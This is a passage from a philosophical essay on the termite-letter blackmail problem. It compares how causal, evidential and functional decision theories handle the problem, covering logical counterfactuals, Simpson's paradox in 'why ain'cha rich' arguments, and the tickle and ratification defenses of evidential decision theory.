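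Fiona's answer is also odd, because when asked what would have happened if she had paid, she described a situation in which no letter comes and she pays nobody. Schwarz objects to this feature of the theory, in a case of ordinary blackmail, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In English, it is trivially true that if Fiona were to pay, she would pay, so she can't be telling us what would happen if she paid. Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders drop their claims about such sentences and say plainly that she is instead supposing that her procedure outputs "pay". Schwarz thinks the natural reading of the English conditional holds the past fixed, but accepts that a reading like Fiona's may become available when the predictor is very reliable.

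Yudkowsky and Soares write that both Carl's and Fiona's hypotheticals contain impossibilities, and that the difference is practical, since Fiona ends up richer across the cases they consider. In the termite case, Carl and Fiona both refuse and do equally well, so the argument against Carl's way of answering has to rest on cases like the random coin.

### Soares's four worlds

In MIRI's exchange, Soares's correspondent suspects that the termite case is contradictory when the predictor is perfect. The correspondent reasons that if I never pay, I get the letter only when I have termites, but if I get the letter and pay, I must not have termites. It then seems that I can change whether I have termites now, and that the best strategy is never to pay until the letter comes, and then to pay.

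Soares answers with his four possible worlds. The agent's response to the letter leaves only two of them consistent. The next table adds what she loses in each world.

| World | Consistent if she would | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Refuse | $1,000,000 |
| No letter, no termites | Refuse | $0 |
| Letter, no termites | Pay | $1,000 |
| No letter, termites | Pay | $1,000,000 |

Each pair has one world with termites and one without, so she can't avoid termites by choosing between the pairs. Her choice only affects whether the letter arrives in the world with termites or the one without. Soares asks whether she is willing to pay $1,000 to make sure the letter shows up only when she doesn't have termites. She has no reason to pay for that, since the letter does no damage.

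He accepts the correspondent's point that an agent in this case can produce a contradiction, but he thinks the same is true of every decision. In a deterministic world, an agent will take only one of her options, so a complete description of the situation in which she takes a different one is inconsistent. A good decision procedure makes the bad outcomes the inconsistent ones.

He illustrates this with an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She is told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. An evidential agent concludes that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and what she was told is true. A causal or functional agent takes the $100 anyway, which makes the statement false.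 Nobody can put such an agent in the situation described, because the way she chooses contradicts the description.

The termite letter works similarly. Suppose the house is sound and the predictor is considering what the owner would do if she got the letter. If she would refuse to pay, the letter would be false, so an honest predictor can't send it. Soares says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Here, the owner never gets the letter when her house is sound, because she would refuse to pay if she did.

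Soares's agent therefore gives weight to worlds that the letter seems to have ruled out, though a causal agent updates on the letter and refuses too. The correspondent is not persuaded that someone who already has the letter should give those worlds weight. FDT may be the best policy to have beforehand, the correspondent says, but a person who cares only about how her own life goes from now on should do what is best given what she has learned. A causal agent could accept the whole table and still say that it describes what kind of person it is good to be, because once she is reading the letter she can no longer end up in either of the two worlds without one.

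### Supposing the impossible

To evaluate paying, Fiona has to suppose that her procedure outputs "pay". If it in fact outputs "refuse", she is supposing something logically impossible, a difficulty that FDT's proponents acknowledge. MIRI's announcement of Soares and Levinstein's paper compares the task to working out how the world would look under different assumptions about which number in {1, 2, 3} is the largest. In ordinary counterfactual reasoning, people imagine different facts under the same logic, but Fiona would have to imagine that different logical truths hold.

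Schwarz gives several reasons to think that this is a serious gap in the theory:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition, which is how proofs by contradiction work. If Fiona's suppositions behave in the same way, then if her procedure output "pay", the house would be infested, and it would also be sound.
- Her probabilities may stop being coherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic refutes.
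- It is unclear what else she should hold fixed. If her procedure gave a different output for this letter, would it also give different outputs in other decision problems?

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that a functional agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction of her would change, and that people answer such questions fairly well in daily life.

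The comparison with mathematicians is limited, because a mathematician who reasons about an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, while Fiona may know that she refuses. MIRI distinguishes the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, on which there has been progress, from the problem of saying what would be the case if a known truth were false.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same problem, because a deterministic causal agent must imagine performing an act that she was never going to perform. But that supposition conflicts with the past and the laws of nature, not with logic. Philosophers have several worked-out theories of what would follow from it, including Lewis's and Gallow's, while FDT has no comparable theory for the logically impossible suppositions it requires.

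Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays in this situation. Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no false mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, and concluded that it doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. The predictor there has modeled her actual function, so to imagine a different prediction she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently.

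In the termite case, though, very little depends on whether the prediction would change. Soares and Levinstein note that the story doesn't determine all the counterfactual probabilities, and that their argument needs only the claim that termites don't depend on the agent's algorithm. Write *k* for the chance that the letter would come if her procedure output "pay". Then:

V(pay) = −$1,000,000p − $1,000k

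V(refuse) = −$1,000,000p

For an infallible predictor, *k* is 1 − p, and setting *k* to 1 gives the figure in the journal version. No value of *k* makes paying better, so Fiona can refuse without knowing how the predictor would have responded. She must still rule out the inference from "my procedure outputs 'pay'" to "my house is sound", which means rejecting the view that anything follows from an impossible supposition. Beyond that, she needs only the common-sense judgment that whether a house has termites doesn't depend on how its owner answers a letter.

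In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind unless the prediction subjunctively depends on her decision procedure. Refusing to pay in the termite case requires much less, since a philosopher who rejects subjunctive dependence altogether can still refuse on causal grounds.

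## What does it cost to be someone who pays?

An owner's disposition to pay can cost her money because it affects whether the predictor writes to her. This is true whether or not paying is the right choice once she has the letter.

### Before any letter comes

Suppose again that 10% of houses have termites and that the predictor is infallible. Being a payer then costs an owner $900 on average. The next table shows where this cost comes from, for 1,000 owners of each type.

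| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters they receive | 900, all at sound houses | 100, all at infested houses |
| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Payments to the predictor | $900,000 | $0 |
| Average loss | $100,900 | $100,000 |

The $900 gap is small only because the predictor demands so little. An evidential owner would also pay $999,000, and if that were the demand, payers would lose $999,100 on average, nearly ten times as much as refusers.

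In Soares and Fallenstein's original stock-market case, the demand is $100 million. A trading machine that would refuse to pay has an expected loss of $0.6 million, all from the possible scandal. A machine that would pay also loses the $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is $100.2 million. The rarer the misfortune, the more often a payer pays, because she gets the message only when the misfortune hasn't happened.

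An evidential agent can accept these figures. Before any letter comes, being disposed to pay is no evidence that her house is sound, so EDT ranks a disposition to refuse above one to pay. She would therefore bind herself to refuse if she could.

As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the letter is always good news for someone who would pay and always bad news for someone who would refuse. A refuser with termites therefore gets a free warning. The usual figures give this warning no value, since the damage is $1,000,000 however early she learns of it. But if prompt treatment would save $50,000, the warning would be worth $5,000 on average to a refuser, over five times what she saves by not paying. A payer with termites gets no letter. She could infer the infestation from its absence if she knew about the scheme, but otherwise she would learn nothing.

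### In what sense does the predictor exploit her?

Yudkowsky and Soares call evidential agents "systematically exploitable", because a competent predictor who knows such an agent can reliably extract money from her. This is true in the sense that the predictor makes money from payers and none from refusers. The predictor can also repeat the scheme with letters about her roof or her drains, since paying once gives her no reason to refuse the next time. If she faces ten such schemes, each about an independent misfortune with a 10% chance, she will on average receive nine letters and pay $9,000 without preventing any of the misfortunes.

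Philosophers often use a stricter standard of exploitation, the Dutch book. This is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one. Each bet looks fair or favorable to her, but together they lose her money whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the world that the agent doesn't.

The termite scheme isn't a Dutch book, because it doesn't take money from every payer and it relies on the predictor's private knowledge of which houses are sound. A payer whose house is infested gets no letter, pays nothing and ends up exactly as poor as a refuser with termites. A payer whose house is sound ends up $1,000 poorer than a refuser with a sound house. The disposition to refuse therefore weakly dominates the disposition to pay, meaning that it never leaves an owner worse off and sometimes leaves her better off.

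Someone else could make an evidential owner certain to lose money compared with a refuser. Suppose she hears about the scheme in advance and foresees that she will pay if she gets the letter. She expects the scheme to cost her $900, so she accepts when a firm offers to block the predictor's mail for $800. She is now $800 poorer than a refuser whether or not she has termites, and the firm didn't need to know anything about her house.

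Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops a case with a similar structure. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice into a box. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor forecasts which she will do and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the light is on.
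- If the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor sets the light by tossing a coin.

The agent can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. Like the termite letter, the light depends both on a forecast of her act and on a fact she can't affect, so once she sees it, her act is evidence about that fact. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If she buys the box, it must contain the check, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, she is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free, but her expected loss is about $3,667 if she buys it. So if she follows EDT, she will buy the box whatever the light shows. She foresees this, pays $2,000 to avoid looking, and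 takes the box for free.

A causal agent looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and ends up $2,000 richer than the evidential agent however the coin lands. This isn't a strict Dutch book, because the evidential agent makes a $4,000 profit when the box contains the check. In the termite case without the mail-blocking firm, by contrast, a payer does worse than a refuser only if her house is sound.

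### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011) give a recent version of the argument behind it in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, and Weatherson (2024) sets it out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. The argument is that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see this in advance, so people who follow CDT must choose an option that foreseeably does worse.

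Comparing how payers and refusers fare can support either paying or refusing in the termite case, depending on which owners are counted. If the predictor is infallible, payers who receive the letter are far better off than refusers who receive it. But among all owners exposed to the scheme, whether or not they receive a letter, refusers are $900 better off on average.

We can also compare payers and refusers whose houses are in the same condition. With an infallible predictor, no such pairs exist among people who get the letter, so the next table assumes a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

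| Owners compared | Payers' average loss | Refusers' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a letter | $13,200 | $500,000 |
| Those with a letter and termites | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Those with a letter and a sound house | $1,000 | $0 |
| Everyone exposed to the scheme | $100,820 | $100,000 |

Among people who receive the letter, refusers do better than payers in infested houses and in sound ones, but far worse when the two groups are combined, because half of the refusers have termites, compared with about 1% of the payers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Similarly, a hospital that admits the sickest patients may do better than its neighbor with both mild and severe cases, yet have a higher death rate overall. A patient who looked only at the overall rates would choose the worse hospital.

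### Which owners face the same choice?

Being richer is a sign of having chosen well only if everyone faced the same choice. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who notices that people in First Class are rich and so decides to fly First Class. This reasoning is obviously bad, but it is harder to say what makes two people's choices the same.

Evidentialists usually answer that we should compare only people who have the same information. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Both have played Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and each saw that the box that might have held $1 million was empty. Another player, Fred, saw $1 million in his, left the extra $1,000 behind and went home richer than either of them. Erica thinks that Fred chose badly, but she denies that his wealth counts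 against her view, because he knew that his box was full and she knew that hers was empty. She holds that people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By this rule, an owner who has received the letter should compare herself only with others who have received it.

Comparing only people who got the letter has some merit, since the homeowner knows that she has it and can no longer become someone who never got one. But this doesn't explain why she should group letter-holders whose houses have termites with those whose houses don't. The payers' average loss among letter-holders is the expected loss that EDT assigns to paying, so someone who judges the options by this average has already assumed EDT. Schwarz and Wells both make this objection in the case of Newcomb's problem.

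Causalists think people face the same choice when the facts outside their control are the same. For Schwarz, practical rationality is about "making the best of the hands you were dealt". Wells illustrates this with an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who leaves the $1,000 behind will usually end up richer than a green-eyed player who takes it, but only because of her eye color. Wells concludes that we can infer rationality from riches only when people had equal opportunities.

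Looking only at payers who received the letter fails this test, because the predictor sends it mainly to payers with sound houses. Comparing everyone exposed to the scheme comes much closer to passing. The predictor doesn't affect whether a house has termites, so payers and refusers are equally likely to have them, and their average losses differ only by the money payers chose to send.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that the appeal to opportunity isn't available to people who accept the usual account of Frankfurt cases. In these cases, someone stands ready to make an agent choose a certain way, but the agent chooses that way unprompted. Even so, a causalist can accept that riches are connected with rationality. Chloe eventually concludes that rational people are those who create the most wealth in the long run, which isn't the same as having the most.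 A payer with a sound house has more money than a refuser with termites, but she made herself $1,000 poorer by paying.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats decision problems as imaginary experiments, which can help us understand what supporters of theories such as FDT want to compare. To test an act, we start when the agent can perform it and hold fixed whatever it doesn't cause. To test a decision theory, we start earlier, when an agent could adopt it, and include the effects of any predictions about people who follow it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does best in the test of acts, while theories that recommend one-boxing do best in the test of theories.

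In the termite case, paying loses money in both experiments. If we test the act of paying, we hold the state of the house fixed, and paying costs $1,000. If we test a theory that recommends paying, we start before the predictor has made its forecast, and with an infallible predictor the theory costs its followers $900 on average. Greene also describes an experiment suited to EDT, in which we hold fixed only the facts that the act gives no evidence about. The state of the house would then vary with the act, and payers would do better. Greene calls this experiment "nonstandard" because it measures a correlation rather than an effect.

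Schwarz thinks that nobody, whether evidentialist, causalist or functional theorist, can justify a choice of comparison group without begging the question. That seems right if the justification has to persuade someone who starts with a different theory. Still, the termite case is worse for evidentialists than Newcomb's problem, where functional theorists also count one-boxers as the winners. Only the evidentialist's own way of counting favors paying in the termite case.

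### Can evidentialists still use the argument in Newcomb's problem?

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, every player sees the same two boxes and knows the same things about them. One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers whether we compare all players or only those with the same evidence, so an evidentialist doesn't have to say which comparison she is relying on, but she does in the termite case.

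Frank Arntzenius had already raised this difficulty in 2008 with a baseball case, which Schwarz describes. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win or lose. If it will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if it will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. An agent who follows EDT therefore bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

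The prediction works much like the termite letter. "Your bet will lose" means that either she bets on the Yankees or the Yankees win, but not both. However, Red Sox bettors come out ahead on days when the Red Sox win, so the case against EDT depends on long-run averages. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this a weakness of Arntzenius's argument. The termite case doesn't have this weakness, because being a payer leaves an owner no better off whether or not the house has termites.

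Ahmed and Price reply that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent and that he averages over "an inappropriate population of acts". An evidentialist could make a similar objection to counting owners who never got a letter. In the baseball case, she can point out that among people who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and those who bet on the Yankees make $1. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of the original argument's appeal. One-boxers seemed able to point to their bank balances without first assuming a theory about which balances matter.

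Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, also defends EDT against Wells's case of the check and the invoice. He denies that evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents when given the same opportunities. According to Weatherson, the objection is that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations when they decide whether to look at the light. They have different evidence about what will happen, because the evidential agent expects to follow EDT later and the causal agent expects to follow CDT.

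Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem. Someone who expects to take one box thinks the opaque box probably contains a million, while someone who expects to take both thinks it is probably empty. If this difference makes the comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use the comparison against CDT. The point also applies to the termite letter. A recipient who knows she will pay is confident that her house is sound, and one who knows she will refuse is confident that it is infested. By Ahmed's standard, then, even the comparison that favors payers may be unfair.

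Weatherson also gives an example that avoids the objection. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon, who can't see the coin but has predicted her strategy, then guesses heads or tails. Under any plausible theory she says "up" after heads. After tails, she says "down" if she follows EDT, because she will then almost certainly get 44 units of value, the most she can get at that point. But this strategy reveals to the demon how the coin landed, so after heads she gets only 40. Her average is 42. Someone who follows the version of CDT that Gallow defends says "up" in both cases, so the demon can't tell how the coin landed. She sometimes wins a prize of 400 after heads, and her average is 127.

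If that prize were worth less than 60, the evidential agent would do better on average. Yet the two agents differ only in what they say after tails, when nobody can win the prize. Average payoffs show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Weatherson therefore thinks they are a poor test of theories that evaluate a choice only by what can still happen. EDT is such a theory, so its defenders can't coherently appeal to average payoffs. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of FDT can.

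### Is the test fair?

Any decision theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Schwarz imagines a dinner host who offers a five-star menu to philosophers with a record of endorsing CDT, while those who have endorsed EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which would work very well if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who followed it. An evidentialist might complain that the termite letter is a similar trick, designed to exploit evidential agents.

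The usual reply is that the dinner host responds to people's theories, while the termite predictor responds only to what they would do. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. Greene makes a similar distinction and compares an unfair problem to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the drug, so that their deaths don't show that the drug is ineffective.

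The termite predictor passes this test. An owner who would pay out of panic gets the same letters as one who would pay because of EDT, and a committed evidentialist who would refuse out of stubbornness gets the same letters as any other refuser. The predictor may have designed the scheme with evidential agents in mind, but its letters depend on whether the owner would pay, not on why.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this idea of fairness is hard to define exactly. They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their functional agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This meets their informal standard because the punishment depends only on behavior, but it seems unfair to Fiona, who always loses, while Carl, their causal agent, might win. The termite scheme doesn't target one agent in this way. The predictor asks about one particular act, which is the same for everyone, and any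 agent can protect her money by refusing.

Functional theorists can use this defense more comfortably than causalists, because Newcomb's predictor also responds only to what people will do, and two-boxers end up poor. Some causalists say the predictor rewards irrationality, but Greene points out that it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A causalist who appeals to the average losses of everyone exposed to the termite scheme therefore invites the reply that two-boxers do badly in an equally fair test. She is more consistent if she compares only people in the same circumstances. Refusers are $1,000 better off than payers whose houses are in the same condition, and two-boxers are $1,000 better off than one-boxers with the same amount in the opaque box.

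## Can an evidential agent refuse by knowing herself better?

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey each argued that a sophisticated evidential agent doesn't choose acts merely because they are good news. Eells held that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her act would give her. Jeffrey, who had developed EDT, held that she should choose only an act that would still look best once she had decided on it. The paper *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats Eells's idea as a defense of EDT as it stands and Jeffrey's as a conservative revision of it. If either idea works in the termite case, an evidential homeowner can refuse to pay.

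### The tickle defense

Eells and Jeffrey were responding to cases like the smoking lesion problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for people without the lesion. Smoking doesn't cause the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't observe whether she has the lesion.

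Suppose she believes that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, smoking is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so a simple evidential agent refrains. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem.

The lesion works by making people want to smoke. If the agent notices that she craves a cigarette, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Among people with the craving, those who resist get cancer as often as those who give in. Once she takes the craving into account, smoking is worth $1,000 more to her than refraining, so she smokes.

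Philosophers call such a signal a "tickle". Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a player of Newcomb's problem whose left little finger tickles whenever the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice of boxes gives her no further evidence about the money.

Few hidden causes produce such a convenient signal. Eells therefore proposed a "metatickle", which consists of facts about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If so, someone who knows her beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the cause from her act. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes this as follows, where T describes the agent's beliefs and desires, A is her act and S is the state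 of the world:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

T screens off the act from the state. An agent who knows T gives each state the same probability whichever act she considers, as a causal agent does. She smokes, and she also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who relies on this defense can't object to two-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

### Ratification

Jeffrey's proposal relies on the difference between deciding to do something and doing it, since people sometimes fail to carry out their decisions. It doesn't require a hidden cause. His rule is to choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you have decided on it, no alternative has a higher expected value.

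Suppose the lesion affects what people decide, but not whether they carry out their decisions. If the agent has decided to refrain, she probably doesn't have the lesion. If she then smoked anyway, she would gain $1,000 and get no bad news, so refraining isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to smoke, she probably has the lesion, but abstaining at the last moment would only lose her $1,000, so smoking is ratifiable.

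### Do these defenses work against the letter?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an evidential agent can't refuse by knowing herself better. Eve, their evidential agent, pays "even if she has perfect self-knowledge", and ratification doesn't help because she pays even if she knows she will. Soares and Levinstein also call the case immune to the tickle defense. Fallenstein had wanted an example of this kind because an AI system would behave correctly in the smoking lesion problem, since it would know its own utility function and therefore whether it valued the equivalent of smoking.

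Unlike the agent in the smoking lesion problem, Eve could know all of her desires before the letter comes and still learn nothing from them about her house. Her self-knowledge may be useful once the letter arrives. If the predictor based the forecast on something Eve can observe in herself, she can work out the forecast and then infer from the letter whether she has termites, before she pays or refuses.

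Whether Eve should still pay depends on whether the predictor forecasts her decision or her act. The first kind of predictor is always right about her decision but can't foresee a failure to carry it out. The second is always right about her act, including any last-minute change. The next table shows what Eve loses in each case, given that she has received the letter.

| Her decision | Her act | Loss if the forecast matches her decision | Loss if the forecast matches her act |
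|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay | Refuses | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Refuse | Refuses | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Refuse | Pays | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the forecast matches Eve's decision, then a decision to pay means that the house is sound. Withholding the money would then save her $1,000, so paying isn't ratifiable. A decision to refuse means that she has termites, and paying after all would add $1,000 to her losses, so refusing is ratifiable. The tickle defense gives the same result, because once Eve knows what she has decided, handing over the money gives her no further evidence about the house.

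If the forecast matches Eve's act, no feeling or resolution of hers screens off the act from the termites. However firmly she has decided to pay, refusing would still mean that the predictor foresaw the refusal and that the house has termites. Only paying is then ratifiable, so she should pay under Jeffrey's rule.

A predictor might also foresee some changes of mind and miss others. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, that the forecast is always right when Eve carries out her decision, and that the predictor foresees a fraction *x* of her failures to do so. If she has decided to pay but withholds the money, then:

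P(termites | letter, decided to pay, refuses) = 0.1x / [0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)]

If the predictor foresees 1% of such failures, this probability is about 0.11%. Her expected loss from withholding the money is then about $1,120, so she does better to pay the $1,000. Paying is ratifiable whenever the predictor foresees more than about 0.9% of her failures to carry out a decision. Refusing is ratifiable only if it foresees less than about 0.011% of them. Between these two figures, neither act is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein are skeptical of ratifiability requirements partly because such requirements sometimes rule out every option.

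In Fallenstein's stock-market version, paying is much harder to ratify because the demand is so large and the scandal was initially so unlikely. Paying is ratifiable only if the researcher foresees at least about 99.8% of the machine's departures from its decisions, and refusing only if the researcher foresees fewer than about 0.8%. Between those thresholds, Jeffrey's rule gives the machine no acceptable option.

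### Which kind of predictor does the story describe?

The wording of the case supports the reading in which the predictor forecasts the act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the letter's two conditions are that "you are going to pay me" and that "you will not pay me". The shorter letter in *termite dilemma* has "You will pay me $1000". None of these phrases mentions what the owner decides or is inclined to do. Yudkowsky and Soares also stipulate that the predictor is infallible. If Eve decided to pay and then withheld the money, a letter sent to a sound house would be false, which the stipulation rules out, so their claim is correct for the case as they wrote it.

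However, when the same literature explains how a predictor could be so accurate, it usually describes one who forecasts decisions. Fallenstein's researcher reads the machine's source code. In the causal graph in the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the letter depends on the agent's predisposition, which also influences her act. If she could observe this predisposition, her act would give her no further evidence about termites. A predictor can use source code or a predisposition to forecast a decision, but wouldn't learn from either about a stray event that later stops the agent from carrying it out.

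In the model of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares give Eve, her predisposition always matches her act, which obscures this difference. If she knew her predisposition, she would be certain of her act and couldn't evaluate the alternative. They add that their results still hold if the match is strong but imperfect. This is true if Eve doesn't know her predisposition, but if she knows it and the forecast depends on nothing else, the tickle defense works.

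For the same reason, replacing the infallible predictor with a fallible one isn't quite trivial. Two predictors could each be right 99% of the time in different ways. One reads people's decisions perfectly and errs only because people fail to carry out 1% of them. The other predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy, whatever they have decided. If Eve knows her own decision, she refuses to pay the first predictor but pays the second, even though they are equally accurate.

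The tickle defense faces a further difficulty if the tickle is Eve's decision, because she can't observe it until she has decided. *Is EDT correct?*, a question posted on a web forum, describes an agent who reaches a conclusion by EDT but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse. According to the post, the agent should reason as if choosing the conclusion, not the final act. But if Eve reasons this way about the letter, she has a new argument for paying. The predictor has forecast her conclusion, so concluding that she should pay would be good news.

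The post also argues that an agent's decision should stop being evidence about unrelated facts once she accounts for what she already knows about her own thinking. This is plausible for a lesion that affects decisions by causing a craving. It is less plausible for a predictor who has followed Eve's reasoning to its end, because the predictor knows her conclusion before she reaches it. The tickle defense helps her only if an earlier inclination that she can observe determines the prediction, or if she can reverse her decision after noticing it.

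### When Eve is certain what she will do

Eve also refuses if she is certain that she will refuse, because the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use excludes any act to which she gives probability zero. But this kind of certainty can make her do anything, as Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977. For example, if she is certain that she will take $1 rather than $100, she takes the $1.

Evidentialists usually reply that nobody is completely certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray could always strike her brain and change her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the cosmic ray problem, a choice between $1 and $100 that Soares also put to his correspondent. In their version, the agent's own expectations are enough to create the problem, and nobody has to tell her that she takes the $100 only if a ray has struck her. If Eve expects to take the $1 unless a ray intervenes, taking the $100 would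 mean that a ray had struck her and she needed a $1,000 hospital visit. So she takes the $1, as she expected.

If she had expected to take the $100, the same reasoning would have led her to take it, because taking the $1 would then have been a sign of a ray. A little uncertainty lets her evaluate both options, but she still takes the better one only if she already expected to.

In the termite letter case, even slight uncertainty about whether she will refuse can remove the benefit Eve would get from being certain. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she will pay, and the forecast matches what she actually does. Even an accidental payment would then mean that her house is sound, so EDT recommends paying, and she was too confident that she would refuse. If the forecast instead matches what she decides, an accidental payment would mean that she has termites and has wasted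 $1,000, so she refuses as she expected.

In the comments on Fallenstein's post, abramdemski applies the tickle defense to the trading machine. The machine recognizes that it is the type of agent that pays, so it expects the researcher to have predicted payment, whatever it does now. Refusing then wouldn't make a scandal more likely, so the machine refuses. But abramdemski finds this implausible, because when the machine imagines refusing, it may well imagine a world in which the researcher foresaw the refusal.

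A second comment adds what abramdemski calls the chicken rule: if the machine can prove what it will do, it does something else. The rule solves the problem of certainty by keeping the machine from ruling out any option in advance, but it also keeps the machine from predicting its own answer. The machine still knows that the researcher has predicted correctly, so it pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Eve can avoid paying only if she is certain she will refuse, and they borrow an objection to this from the philosopher James Joyce. If evidential agents reliably do well only when someone else has identified the best act and made them certain that they will choose it, then EDT can't claim to be the correct theory of rational choice, because the theory was supposed to find the best act. This is a good objection to relying on certainty, but it is less effective against ratification, because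 under Jeffrey's rule Eve supposes each decision in turn, and nobody has to tell her beforehand which one is right.

An agent's beliefs about her own choice can also change as she deliberates. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues against Jeffrey's later view that Newcomb problems aren't genuine decisions. According to Joyce, an agent's beliefs about her available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create new evidence as she makes up her mind, and this evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation. Joyce uses this point against EDT, since it means that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and so real counterexamples to the theory. But it also raises the question of what an evidential agent would come to believe about herself if she deliberated for long enough.

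### Deliberation and metatickles

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent gets to know her own mind. Brian Skyrms modeled the process in the 1980s, and Huttegger and Khan have recently developed the model further. They don't discuss the termite letter, but the models also apply to Eve because her payoffs have the same structure as those in Newcomb's problem, with one option $1,000 better in either state.

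In Skyrms's model, the agent starts with some probability of choosing each act. She becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value, and this changes her beliefs about the world. Skyrms also assumes, in line with Eells's idea, that her act gives her less and less evidence about the state of the world as she approaches certainty about her choice.

Suppose Eve begins undecided. Paying looks better to her as long as the probability of termites is more than 0.1 percentage points lower given that she pays than given that she refuses, so she becomes more inclined to pay. This difference shrinks as she becomes more certain that she will pay. When it reaches 0.1 points, the two options look equally good and she stops deliberating, almost sure that she will pay. She would end up certain of refusing only if she had started out nearly certain of it.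 Skyrms described the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem as almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Eells replied that an agent who urgently needs to act will avoid getting stuck in this way. Huttegger objects that urgency isn't part of EDT, so this reply amounts to a new decision theory. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption about when the evidence disappears. He assumes the agent expects that, by the end of deliberation, her act will give her no evidence about the state, even if she is still unsure what she will do. She therefore keeps learning about herself even when her options are tied. In Newcomb's problem, she may lean toward one box at first, but as the correlation weakens she becomes certain that she will take both. On the same assumptions, Eve may lean toward paying at first but ends up refusing.

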